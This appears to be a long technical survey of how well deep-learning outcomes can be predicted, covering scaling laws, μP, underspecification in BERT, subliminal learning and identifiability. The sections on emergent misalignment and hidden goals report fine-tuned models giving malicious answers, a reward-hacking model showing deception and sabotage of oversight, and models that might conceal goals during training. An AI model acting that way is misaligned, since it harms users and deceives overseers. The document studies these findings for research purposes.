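Words that are close together are more strongly related than words far apart. Suppose the strength of the relation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−κ). (Cagnetta and colleagues call this exponent β, but it has nothing to do with the β in the law above.) A model has to detect this relation in a limited sample, where chance coincidences have a strength of about P^(−1/2). The relation stands out only if n^(−κ) is larger than P^(−1/2), so the furthest useful distance is about

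n* = P^(1/(2κ))

A longer context also makes the next token easier to predict. Suppose the remaining uncertainty, above its eventual minimum, falls as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives

L(P) − L(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/(2κ))

so the exponent of the scaling law is γ/(2κ). No one has to fit it to the curve it is meant to predict.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities in two text datasets. For TinyStories, simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and κ is 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, taken from Wikipedia, γ is 0.265 and κ is 0.94, which gives 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained small transformers on different amounts of each dataset. The exponents measured from the training results agreed with the predictions, within their error ranges, for all eight points of the WikiText curve and for up to ten of the first twelve on TinyStories.

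The theory also predicts how quickly a model learns to use each length of context, and this prediction is harder to get right by luck. Rescaling these learning curves using γ and κ should make them all fall on a single curve, and they largely did.

This is a real derivation, and it partly meets the test that Simon and colleagues set for the field. But it still depends on training, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. There are too many possible contexts to measure it by counting words. Several kinds of model gave similar values, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. On WikiText, the relation between tokens does not follow one power law at all distances, and they used the part that covers distances up to about 32 tokens.

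The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach well. Measurements on TinyStories support this for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, and on artificial languages another type of network has learned faster than the formula allows. The largest useful distance in their experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can take in more than 100,000. The theory gives only the exponent, so forecasting the loss itself would still require fitting two constants.

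A small error in an exponent also causes a large error in a long extrapolation. With the central estimate of the exponent for WikiText, halving the part of the loss that more data can remove takes about 136 times as much text. At the ends of the error range, it takes 65 times or nearly 400 times as much.

### From loss to test scores

Most users care about what a model can do, so forecasters have tried to predict test scores as well as loss. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, did this in two steps for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects. They first fitted the loss on the exam's answers as a function of computation, using models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into the percentage of correct answers. Loss predicted accuracy reliably even for three model families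 from other organisations, which they had left out of the fit.

Held and colleagues' result depended heavily on the question format. When a model only had to give the letter of the right answer, the amount of computation explained 28% of the variation in loss, and the best accuracy was 82.0%. When it had to continue the question with the answer's text, computation explained 68% of the variation, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. They settled on a format that scores the letter and text together, for which computation explained 61% of the variation and the best accuracy was 81.3%. This format is a sensible way to measure a model, but they chose it partly because it made the trend smooth, so their success does not show that a test chosen for other reasons would be equally predictable.

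Because of how a test is marked, its score can jump while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model with a loss of ℓ on each token gives the whole correct answer a probability of e^(−20ℓ). As ℓ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that probability rises from 0.005% to only 1.8%, but it reaches 14% when ℓ is 0.1 and 37% when ℓ is 0.05. The score seems to jump although the model has improved steadily, and someone who tracks ℓ can predict the rise.

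An average can also hide a genuinely sudden change. If a skill matters for 1% of the text and the loss on that text abruptly drops from 3 to 1, the overall loss falls by only 0.02. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, who separated examples by type and found breakthroughs in particular skills beneath smooth loss curves. More lenient scoring does not help here, because the forecaster has to know which examples to watch and may not know before the skill appears.

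The evidence on how often test scores are predictable is mixed. A re-examination of one earlier set of results found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Some scores rose suddenly, and others got worse with scale. Changing the experimental setup could also make a smooth trend irregular or remove it. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a formula with two constants accurately describes test accuracy as a function of computation, without using loss. The tested models had up to 17 billion weights, and the claim applies when the ratio of tokens to weights stays fixed. These findings are compatible if scores are predictable for some tests within a fixed training recipe but much less predictable across tests and recipes.

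The two-step method can fail at either step. The Delphi team used it to forecast scores on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) repeated the GSM8K forecast while holding back more of the large models. The S-shaped curve still fitted well, but the forecast failed because the first step, from computation to loss on the written solutions, became inaccurate. That step is supposedly the easier one, and most of the attention goes to the jump in test scores.

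An average score can also hide differences between groups of questions or users. Held and colleagues found that with more computation, the gaps between academic subjects on MMLU mostly narrowed, but some gaps between regional varieties of English did not. Varieties from places with more English-speaking internet users generally improved faster, which a single scaling law for English would miss. This is presumably because the training text contained more of those varieties.

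For some properties, the early part of the large run may be a better guide than a set of small runs. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained copies of a model were better predictors of which text it would memorise by the end of training than smaller, fully trained models were. But this forecast is only available after much of the money has been spent.

A correct forecast of a model's test scores may not predict how useful the model will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

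### Forecasting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer usually wants to predict a success rate, which cannot exceed 100% and may level off well below that. A natural formula for it is

R(C) = R_max / (1 + C₀/C)

where C is the computation spent on this stage, R_max is the ceiling and C₀ is the computation needed to get halfway there. The difficulty is that early results contain little information about the ceiling. Suppose one recipe has a ceiling of 60% with C₀ = 10, and another has a ceiling of 90% with C₀ = 15. At C = 1, their success rates are 5.5% and 5.6%, and at C = 2, they are 10.0% and 10.6%. Ordinary noise would hide these differences. At C = 100, the rates are 55% and 78%.

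Short runs can therefore rank recipes wrongly or fail to distinguish them, unless they last long enough for the curve to bend. The curve also describes a run that uses the same recipe throughout. The K2 Team changed the mixture of tasks when its small model began producing too little variety, and it is unclear whether a curve fitted before such a change still applies afterward.

### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

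A scaling-law forecast depends on the large model being as well tuned as the small ones. If the learning rate suits the small models better, the large ones will do worse than they could, and the fitted exponent will be too low. Held and colleagues warn that inconsistent tuning can distort scaling results in this way. Tuning the large model directly would mean training it many times, which the forecast was supposed to avoid.

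The maximal update parameterisation (μP) is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates to its width, the number of neurons in each layer. The rules let a developer tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it, after a known conversion, on a wide one. Simon and colleagues include μP among their evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging, because μP separates the effect of one hyperparameter from the rest of training.

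The two-weight network f = ab, trained to output 3, is enough to show why width matters. Place n such pairs side by side and add up their outputs:

f = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Suppose the weights start at random values with mean 0 and variance 1. Once the network fits the example, the sharpness is twice the sum of the squared weights. In a wide network with n pairs this is about 4n, so gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/(4n) = 1/(2n). The limit is 0.005 with 100 pairs and 0.00005 with 10,000 pairs. A learning rate that works well in the narrow network would make the wide one diverge.

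One remedy is to divide the output by √n. The sharpness is then about 4 at any large width, so the learning rate limit is about 0.5. However, each step now changes the weight aⱼ by 2η(3 − f)bⱼ/√n, which shrinks as the network gets wider. In a very wide network, each weight hardly moves, and the output changes only because the small changes to many weights add up. This is called lazy training, and it barely changes the network's internal features.

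μP instead divides the output by n and multiplies the learning rate by n, so that η = cn for some constant c. Each step now changes aⱼ by 2c(3 − f)bⱼ, whatever the width. Near the solution, training is stable if c is below 1/s, where s is the average of aⱼ² + bⱼ² over all the pairs. For small steps, s comes to about 6.3 at every large width, so the limit on c is always about 0.16. A developer can find a good c with 100 pairs and use it with 10,000. The word "maximal" refers to the size of the weights' changes, which are as large as they can be without making the output grow with width.

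Language models have many layers and are usually trained with Adam or AdamW, so their rules differ in detail. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The initial weights are random, so their contributions largely cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Initial weights of size 1/√n keep its size steady as n grows. During training, the gradient pushes each weight in a direction that matches its input. These changes add up instead of cancelling, so their combined effect grows as n.

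Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. The input to a neuron with n incoming weights therefore changes by roughly ηn, so the learning rate for hidden layers has to fall as 1/n. If the best rate at width 256 is 0.004, the best rate at width 4,096 should be 16 times smaller, or 0.00025. The first layer keeps the same learning rate because its number of inputs does not grow with the network. The output layer needs a learning rate and initial weights that both scale as 1/n.

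Hoffmann and colleagues did not follow this rule. In one set of their experiments, the learning rate fell from 0.0002 for the smallest models to 0.000125 for the largest, while the width rose more than sixfold. A rate proportional to 1/n would have fallen by the same factor as the width rose. Their exponents therefore describe a particular way of setting the learning rate as well as the effects of size and data. Their large models were not necessarily badly tuned, since the rate could have been too low for the small models and about right for the large ones.

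Where the width argument applies, it implies that each step has an effect of steady size as a network widens, so the curve of final loss against c should settle into a fixed shape. But it does not establish how wide the small network must be before the lowest point of that curve stops moving, so developers have to check this by tuning networks of several widths.

### Depth, weight decay and length of training

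Large models also have more layers than small ones, which the width argument does not cover. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. If a network has m layers and their outputs are random and unrelated, the total grows as √m, so dividing each output by √m keeps it steady. But training can push all the layers in the same direction, and the total change then grows as m. Dividing by √m still leaves a change that grows as √m, so a developer would also have to make the changes within each layer smaller, or divide by more. These remedies affect training differently, because some leave each layer of a deep network almost unchanged. Choosing between them requires a further argument about what each layer should learn.

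Weight decay causes a different problem. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a hyperparameter. In a small network with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, shrinking alone would leave less than 1% of each initial weight after 50,000 steps. In a network 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16, so with the same λ, 73% would remain after the same number of steps. Weight decay therefore has much less effect in the wider network.

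Multiplying λ by 16 would restore the original rate of shrinking. But the width argument compares the sizes of single steps, while weight decay acts over thousands of them, so the argument does not establish whether the shrinking rate should stay the same. A larger model also usually trains on more text, which requires more steps or larger batches. Either change affects how much noise and shrinkage the weights accumulate by the end of training.

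Held and colleagues set their hyperparameters with formulas that depend on model width and total compute. They describe the formulas as heuristics, extended from a configuration that other researchers had already tuned. Their models trained stably enough to give clean scaling laws, but using the same formulas at a thousand times the compute would be another extrapolation that developers need to test.

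## Predicting behaviour outside the training data

A scaling law forecasts a model's loss on text that resembles its training text. Users also give the model inputs unlike any it trained on, which is called distribution shift. Low loss is a poor guide to how the model will respond to these inputs, because many functions can fit the same examples and still give different outputs elsewhere. This problem is called underspecification.

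### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a network computes f(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is an object's shape (1 for round, −1 for square) and x₂ is its colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). Every training example is either round and red, with a correct output of 1, or square and blue, with a correct output of −1. A rule that uses only shape gets every example right, and so does a rule that uses only colour, but the two rules give different outputs for a round blue object.

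The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. Both weights have the same gradient, so every step changes them by the same amount and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. That difference is also the network's output for a round blue object. If the starting weights are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, half of all runs will classify that object by shape and half by colour. Every run reaches zero loss, so held-out examples of the same two kinds would not show which rule a run had learned.

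Now suppose the colour input is twice as large, 2 for red and −2 for blue. Each step then moves the colour weight twice as far as the shape weight. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, 63% of runs go by colour, and if it is 0.1, more than 99.9% do. A training procedure's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some of the functions that fit the training data more often than others. Researchers can calculate it for this network but not yet for a language model.

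### Equal test scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found similar behaviour in a real language model. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On held-out pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

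McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentences constructed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. On pairs like this, accuracy averaged 19% across the 100 runs and ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would have given 50%, so most runs relied heavily on the shortcut, but to very different degrees. Only one of the six broad categories in HANS showed such a large spread, so a forecaster would have had to know which category to examine.

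Picking the run with the best test score would probably not have helped. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-Base 1,000 times on a different task. The 15% of runs that scored best on one held-out set beat the average by only 0.09% on another, so their lead on the first set was mostly luck. BERT-Large was less stable, and its runs differed in real quality about ten times as much.

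The differences on HANS correspond to differences in the weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers sorted the 100 models by which valley of the loss they had ended in. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on the word-overlap sentences.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) studies how such splits change with scale. In one experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary. The rules disagree about a sentence like "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move." Zhao and colleagues trained each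 type of network with 80 random seeds and tested it on sentences that separate the rules. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% by following the English rule, but some scored 0% by following the word-order rule, depending on the seed.

They found a different kind of split on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They took a model with half a billion weights, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training it on news text mixed with exam questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, one group stayed near zero while another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every run scored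 around 25% or higher. A model three times as large had no group near zero even when questions made up only 10%.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the answers, so strict marking was not their only cause. The ordinary training loss, by contrast, had a smooth distribution with a single peak. More data or a larger model removed the split on MMLU, where one group of runs had failed to learn something. The question task is less reassuring, because both of its rules fit the training questions and some runs still learned the wrong one when all the additional sentences favoured the right one.

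### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python, answered with code that had security holes. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

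How often narrow fine-tuning leads to misaligned answers in other areas depends on the model, the data and the questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on narrow datasets about medicine, finance and sport. On 168 questions from other areas, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned. Some of the lower rates in other studies may have little to do with malicious data. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on crude but harmless ones, and judged 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers misaligned. It compares these figures with a published rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

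Few researchers seem to have expected the original result. Before releasing their paper, Betley and colleagues showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes them as saying that researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mention of Hitler. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they had expected the results. But the researchers were rating listed results, which is easier than thinking of them.

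A later experiment by the same group shows that checking training examples individually can reveal little about how the model will behave. Qureshi describes it in his introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, who leads the group. They trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, and the model began to identify itself as Hitler. It could have fitted the data equally well by memorising the 90 facts separately.

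Wang and colleagues at OpenAI have given the most developed explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, pretraining on human writing had already given the model a representation of malicious characters, and the bad advice activated it.

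OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning fit this account. Rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers again produced broad misalignment, although a reward is a single number, with much less information than a written answer. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that features associated with a helpful assistant become weaker in misaligned models. Restoring the feature that weakened most brought the misalignment score below 1%.

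Other results are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks. They found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore come from losing earlier safety training, which almost any further training can erode.

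None of these explanations can yet predict the effect of a new dataset. The toxic persona feature sometimes gave a warning before misaligned answers appeared in tests, but only after fine-tuning had begun. Zhang and colleagues came closer by using a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how safely it later answered different questions. But they fitted their formula to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so the method requires training and testing that model first.

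An explanation must also account for why a model generalises from bad advice to malice instead of learning only to give bad advice. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one and easier to reach through training. They tried to reach a better-behaved solution by varying the learning rate schedule, but no schedule produced clearly better behaviour at an equal or lower training loss. They tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, so a less harmful solution may still exist.

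### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is just as surprising, but a theorem identifies a condition under which it should happen. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and used it to generate sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the animal and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student acquired the preference, but not when the two models had started from different initial weights.

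*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theorem, which applies to a student that starts with the same initial weights as its teacher. Under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. A network with two weights, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, illustrates why.

Suppose both models start at w = (0, 0), and one step of training on a trait moves the teacher to (0.1, 0). The trait is the output for the input (1, 0), which is now 0.1 for the teacher. The student is never trained on that input, only to match the teacher's output for (1, 2), which is also 0.1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the student to (0.01, 0.02), so its output for (1, 0) rises from 0 to 0.01. If the student trains on (−1, 2) instead, the target is −0.1 and the step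 moves it to (0.01, −0.02), which also raises its output for (1, 0) to 0.01.

The same thing happens in larger networks when the changes are small. Let δ be the change in the teacher's weights and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student's step is proportional to JᵀJδ. Its inner product with δ is proportional to ‖Jδ‖², which is never negative, whatever inputs the student trains on.

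The argument fails if the student and teacher don't share a starting point. A student that starts at (0, 1) outputs 2 for both training inputs. Training it towards the teacher's output for (1, 2) lowers its output for (1, 0) to −0.19, but training it on (−1, 2) instead raises that output to 0.21.

The calculation assumes that the teacher has changed only slightly and that the student takes one small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's exact outputs. In practice, a student takes thousands of steps, often with another optimiser, and may see only text sampled from the teacher.

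Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that recognised handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and the student learned to match only the extra three. The student then classified more than 50% of digits correctly, when guessing would give 10%, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Kitkana and Arora used the same kind of experiment to check whether the alignment lasts beyond the first step (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026). They found that it stayed weak but positive throughout training and helped cause the student's learning.

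Tang and colleagues tested the condition itself in language models. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows their results for small Pythia models trained on number sequences.

| Teacher and student | Affected students | Median rise in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
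| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing initial weights makes the effect much stronger in these models, but it is not necessary. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition. Some of the preference is transmitted in another way. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, and still found 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia. In OLMo, another family of models, only 5% to 36% remained. Sharing initial weights also mattered less in OLMo, since the effect was at least as strong between models that shared only their pretraining text.

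Studies also disagree about whether the effect depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when training updates all of a model's weights, instead of only a small set of added weights as in LoRA. But Tang and colleagues found the effect when they updated every weight in a model with 160 million of them. So although the theorem gives the direction of the effect for one small step, its size in a real training run still has to be measured by experiment.

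### The argument for studying internal structure

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues in five steps that nobody can reliably align powerful AI systems (get them to try to do what people want) without a theory of how training data produces behaviour.

1. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data and behave differently elsewhere. The experiments with BERT and with question formation support this directly.
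2. These differences come from the networks' internal structure, meaning the algorithms and representations they have learned. This is almost true by definition, since a network's weights determine its outputs. It is more contentious that people can describe the structure in a useful way. Biderman and colleagues point to research in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts found different features in the same kind of model.
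3. Patterns in the data shape that structure. Simple linear networks, for example, learn the strongest patterns in their data first.
4. Most alignment methods work by changing the data a model effectively trains on, whether through selected examples or human ratings. They therefore affect the structure only indirectly.
5. Even data that single out the intended behaviour as the best solution may not produce it. Singular learning theory shows that, with limited data, Bayesian learning can favour a simpler solution with a higher loss. A rough shortcut may well be simpler than a faithful account of human values.

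They conclude that tests and adjustments alone cannot justify confidence in how an advanced system will behave in new situations.

The fifth step has the least support, because the result concerns Bayesian learning and gradient descent is a different procedure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one study of small transformers in which training approached a simple solution before settling on a more complex one, as the theory suggests. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the study's setting is very different from a model learning human values.

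The third step is also not enough for prediction. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the same kind of number sequences depended heavily on the student's initial weights. In the question task, models trained on identical data learned opposite rules. A theory would have to consider the data, the initial weights and the training procedure together.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the objection that engineers can manage without a theory by citing the history of steam engines. People built these engines by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and engineers needed thermodynamics to make them safe. The comparison supports the value of theory under extreme conditions, but it does not show that AI systems will reach such conditions before engineers have learned to handle them by trial and error.

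Critics who think such a theory is out of reach would rather work on policy and on safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large models, though they concede that it may be impossible to understand models well enough for safety. If so, their argument would still hold, but it would be a reason not to rely on alignment.

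### Whether training favours hidden goals

Underspecification is most worrying when one of the solutions that fit the training data is a model with a hidden goal. Such a model would behave well in training because this would help it pursue that goal later, so its training loss could be as low as that of a model with the intended goal. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce a model with a hidden goal.

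One argument for expecting hidden goals is based on counting. A huge number of goals could give a model a reason to behave well during training, and its developers intended only a few of them. If training selected one of these goals at random, the model would probably end up with a hidden goal.

Critics reply that the counting argument would also rule out successful deep learning. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label a thousand new yes-or-no examples, and nearly all of them are about half right. Trained networks often do far better than that, so training does not pick at random. Counting doesn't predict what the network for shapes and colours learns either. Infinitely many weight settings fit each rule, yet the share of runs that go by colour can be 63% or over 99.9%, depending on the scale of the starting weights. This reply defeats the counting argument, but it does not show that hidden goals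 are unlikely, because training's bias could favour them.

Arguments from simplicity conflict about which goal a model will learn. If training favours simple solutions, a model may end up with a crude goal and an understanding of how to satisfy its developers, since that could be simpler than internalising everything they care about. But a model with a hidden goal also has to reason about when to conceal it, which a model with the intended goal does not. Choosing between these arguments would require a measure of simplicity that matches what training favours in large models.

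The known examples are only weak evidence about which goals training favours. BERT's reliance on word overlap when comparing sentences shows that training can favour a shortcut, but that shortcut is not a goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues, in a 2024 study of deceptive models, also treated the biases of pretraining and safety training as important for judging the risk of deception.

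### Forecasting a distribution of outcomes

Training is deterministic once the data, initial weights, batch order and exact arithmetic are fixed, so in principle someone could predict a run's outcome by carrying out the run in full. A useful forecast has to work with less information. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one initial weight can be enough to send a run into a different valley of the loss. For BERT, models in different valleys followed different rules. If both findings hold for the same model, nobody could predict from a summary of the training recipe which rule a particular run will learn.

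Such changes matter much less soon after training begins, so an early checkpoint may determine much of what the recipe does not. But pretraining does not remove the problem, since all of McCoy and colleagues' runs started from the same pretrained model.

Sohl-Dickstein's fractal borders between successful and failed training show how little extra precision can sometimes help prediction. Suppose a forecaster knows two learning rates only to within a distance ε. Predictions are then unreliable within about ε of the border. Covering a border of dimension D takes roughly ε^(−D) squares of side ε, so the unreliable area shrinks in proportion to ε^(2−D). For a smooth border, D is 1, and doubling the precision halves that area. Halving it takes about 2.3 times the precision when D is 1.17, the lowest dimension he measured, and about 10¹⁵ times when D is 1.98, the highest.

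The borders between one learned rule and another may be smoother than these borders between convergence and divergence. But if some are as rough as the roughest of these, better measurements would hardly improve a forecast near them, and the best available answer would be a probability.

Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the probability that a run acquires an ability and how well the successful runs perform. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. Tracking these two quantities would have given a forecaster a much smoother trend to extend than training a single network of each size.

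Checking such a forecast takes many runs. If a developer fine-tunes a model 80 times and never sees a bad outcome, the result rules out a failure rate above 3.7% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 1% is still quite possible. For pretraining, developers would have to estimate the distribution from smaller models, but its shape can change with size. In the question task, a split between 0% and 100% appeared with six layers, but the three-layer networks showed no sign of it.

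## Telling apart the causes of what a network learns

A correct forecast does not show which part of training produced the result. If two explanations fit every run anyone has observed, more runs of the same kind cannot show which is right. A cause or parameter is identifiable when different values would lead to different observations. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) defines a statistical model p(x|w) with weights w as identifiable if no two settings of w give the same distribution of x.

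In the network f = abx, someone who sees only inputs and outputs can identify the product ab but not the individual weights a and b. Reading the weights directly would reveal a and b, so identifiability depends on what an observer can measure or change.

Identifiability differs from correlation. Suppose a company has always trained its larger models on more text. Low loss then correlates with both model size and the amount of text, and the company cannot separate their effects using its existing records. Training one large model on little text would begin to separate them. Identifiability also differs from interpretability, which is whether a person can understand something. The learning rate and the batch size are easy to understand, yet their effects can be very hard to tell apart.

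### Learning rate and batch size

The gradient from a batch of B random examples equals the true gradient plus an error with variance σ²/B, where σ² is the variance for a single example. A step with learning rate η multiplies this error by η, so it adds a variance of η²σ²/B to the weight. If training time means the learning rate times the number of steps, one unit of time contains 1/η steps. The variance added per unit of time is therefore

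(1/η) × η²σ²/B = (η/B)σ²

When the steps are small, training behaves approximately like a continuous process with random shocks, described by a stochastic differential equation:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) σ dW

Here dW is the random shock in a short time dt. The learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio η/B, so the equation predicts the same behaviour for a learning rate of 0.1 with a batch of 256 as for 0.2 with a batch of 512. Simon and colleagues describe the practical version of this result, the linear scaling rule, under which doubling both settings and halving the number of steps leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. For optimisers such as Adam, according to the theory they cite, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so doubling the learning rate would mean quadrupling the batch from 256 to 1,024.

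Changing one setting alone does not fully separate the two. Doubling the learning rate doubles its ratio to the batch size, and so does halving the batch size. If the approximation holds, those two runs therefore also look alike after equal training time. An experiment can separate the two by keeping the ratio fixed and raising both settings until the approximation fails.

Suppose the correct outputs for the one-weight network vary around 3 with variance 1, and the loss is the average of (w − y)² over the examples. The weight ends up fluctuating around 3 with variance (η/B)/(1 − η), whereas the differential equation predicts η/B.

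| Learning rate | Batch size | Predicted by the equation | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 256 | 0.00039 | 0.00043 |
| 0.2 | 512 | 0.00039 | 0.00049 |
| 0.4 | 1,024 | 0.00039 | 0.00065 |
| 0.8 | 2,048 | 0.00039 | 0.00195 |

The first two runs differ in variance by 12.5%, which ordinary measurement noise could hide, but the last has 4.5 times the variance of the first. The ratio was the same in every run, so it cannot explain this difference, which is caused by the size of the steps. Another way to isolate step size is to compute every gradient on the whole dataset, which removes the batch noise.

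Simon and colleagues warn that hyperparameters confound scientific experiments. For example, a researcher who compares two batch sizes at one learning rate also compares two levels of noise.

### Weights without a fixed role

Many networks use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, an operation called ReLU. For an input x, a neuron with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a contributes a × max(0, bx) to the output. Multiplying b by any positive number c and dividing a by c leaves this contribution unchanged for every x. Each neuron in a layer can be rescaled independently in this way, so a large incoming weight does not by itself mean that an input matters.

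In classical statistical models, each parameter has a definite role, and its fitted value helps explain the model's answers. Watanabe calls models without this property singular, and they include most neural networks. He concludes that checking a singular model's parameters cannot show whether it learned as its designer intended.

The conclusion holds for individual weights, but the weights together still determine the function exactly, so anyone who has them can compute the output for any input. The difficulty is that different weights can give the same function, and a network has far too many possible inputs to check one by one. Grouping together all the settings that give the same function does not generally make the description easier to understand. For f = abx, it would replace each pair of weights with the product ab, but Watanabe points out that around a singular setting, the space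 of these groups generally has infinitely many dimensions.

He adds that the preference of Bayesian learning for simpler solutions when data are limited makes it hard to tell a fault from normal learning. With n examples, the solutions that dominate are those in the region with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ measures the complexity of the solutions there. Suppose one region has L = 0.10 and λ = 1, and another has L = 0.09 and λ = 10. The simpler region dominates up to about 8,100 examples, and then the other takes over. The weights jump although nothing has gone wrong.

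### Do flat minima cause good generalisation?

A flat minimum, or one with low sharpness, is a solution around which the loss rises slowly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that such solutions generalise better. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017, when they found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and higher test error. A popular explanation is that the noise of small batches moves the weights out of sharp minima and into flat ones, which generalise better. But Keskar and colleagues changed the batch size, which could have affected sharpness and test error separately.

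Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, challenged the second link, between sharpness and test error, by rescaling ReLU neurons. As the earlier pairs of weights with ab = 3 showed, rescaling can raise the sharpness more than a hundredfold without changing the function, and therefore the test error. This rules out any law that derives test error from raw sharpness alone.

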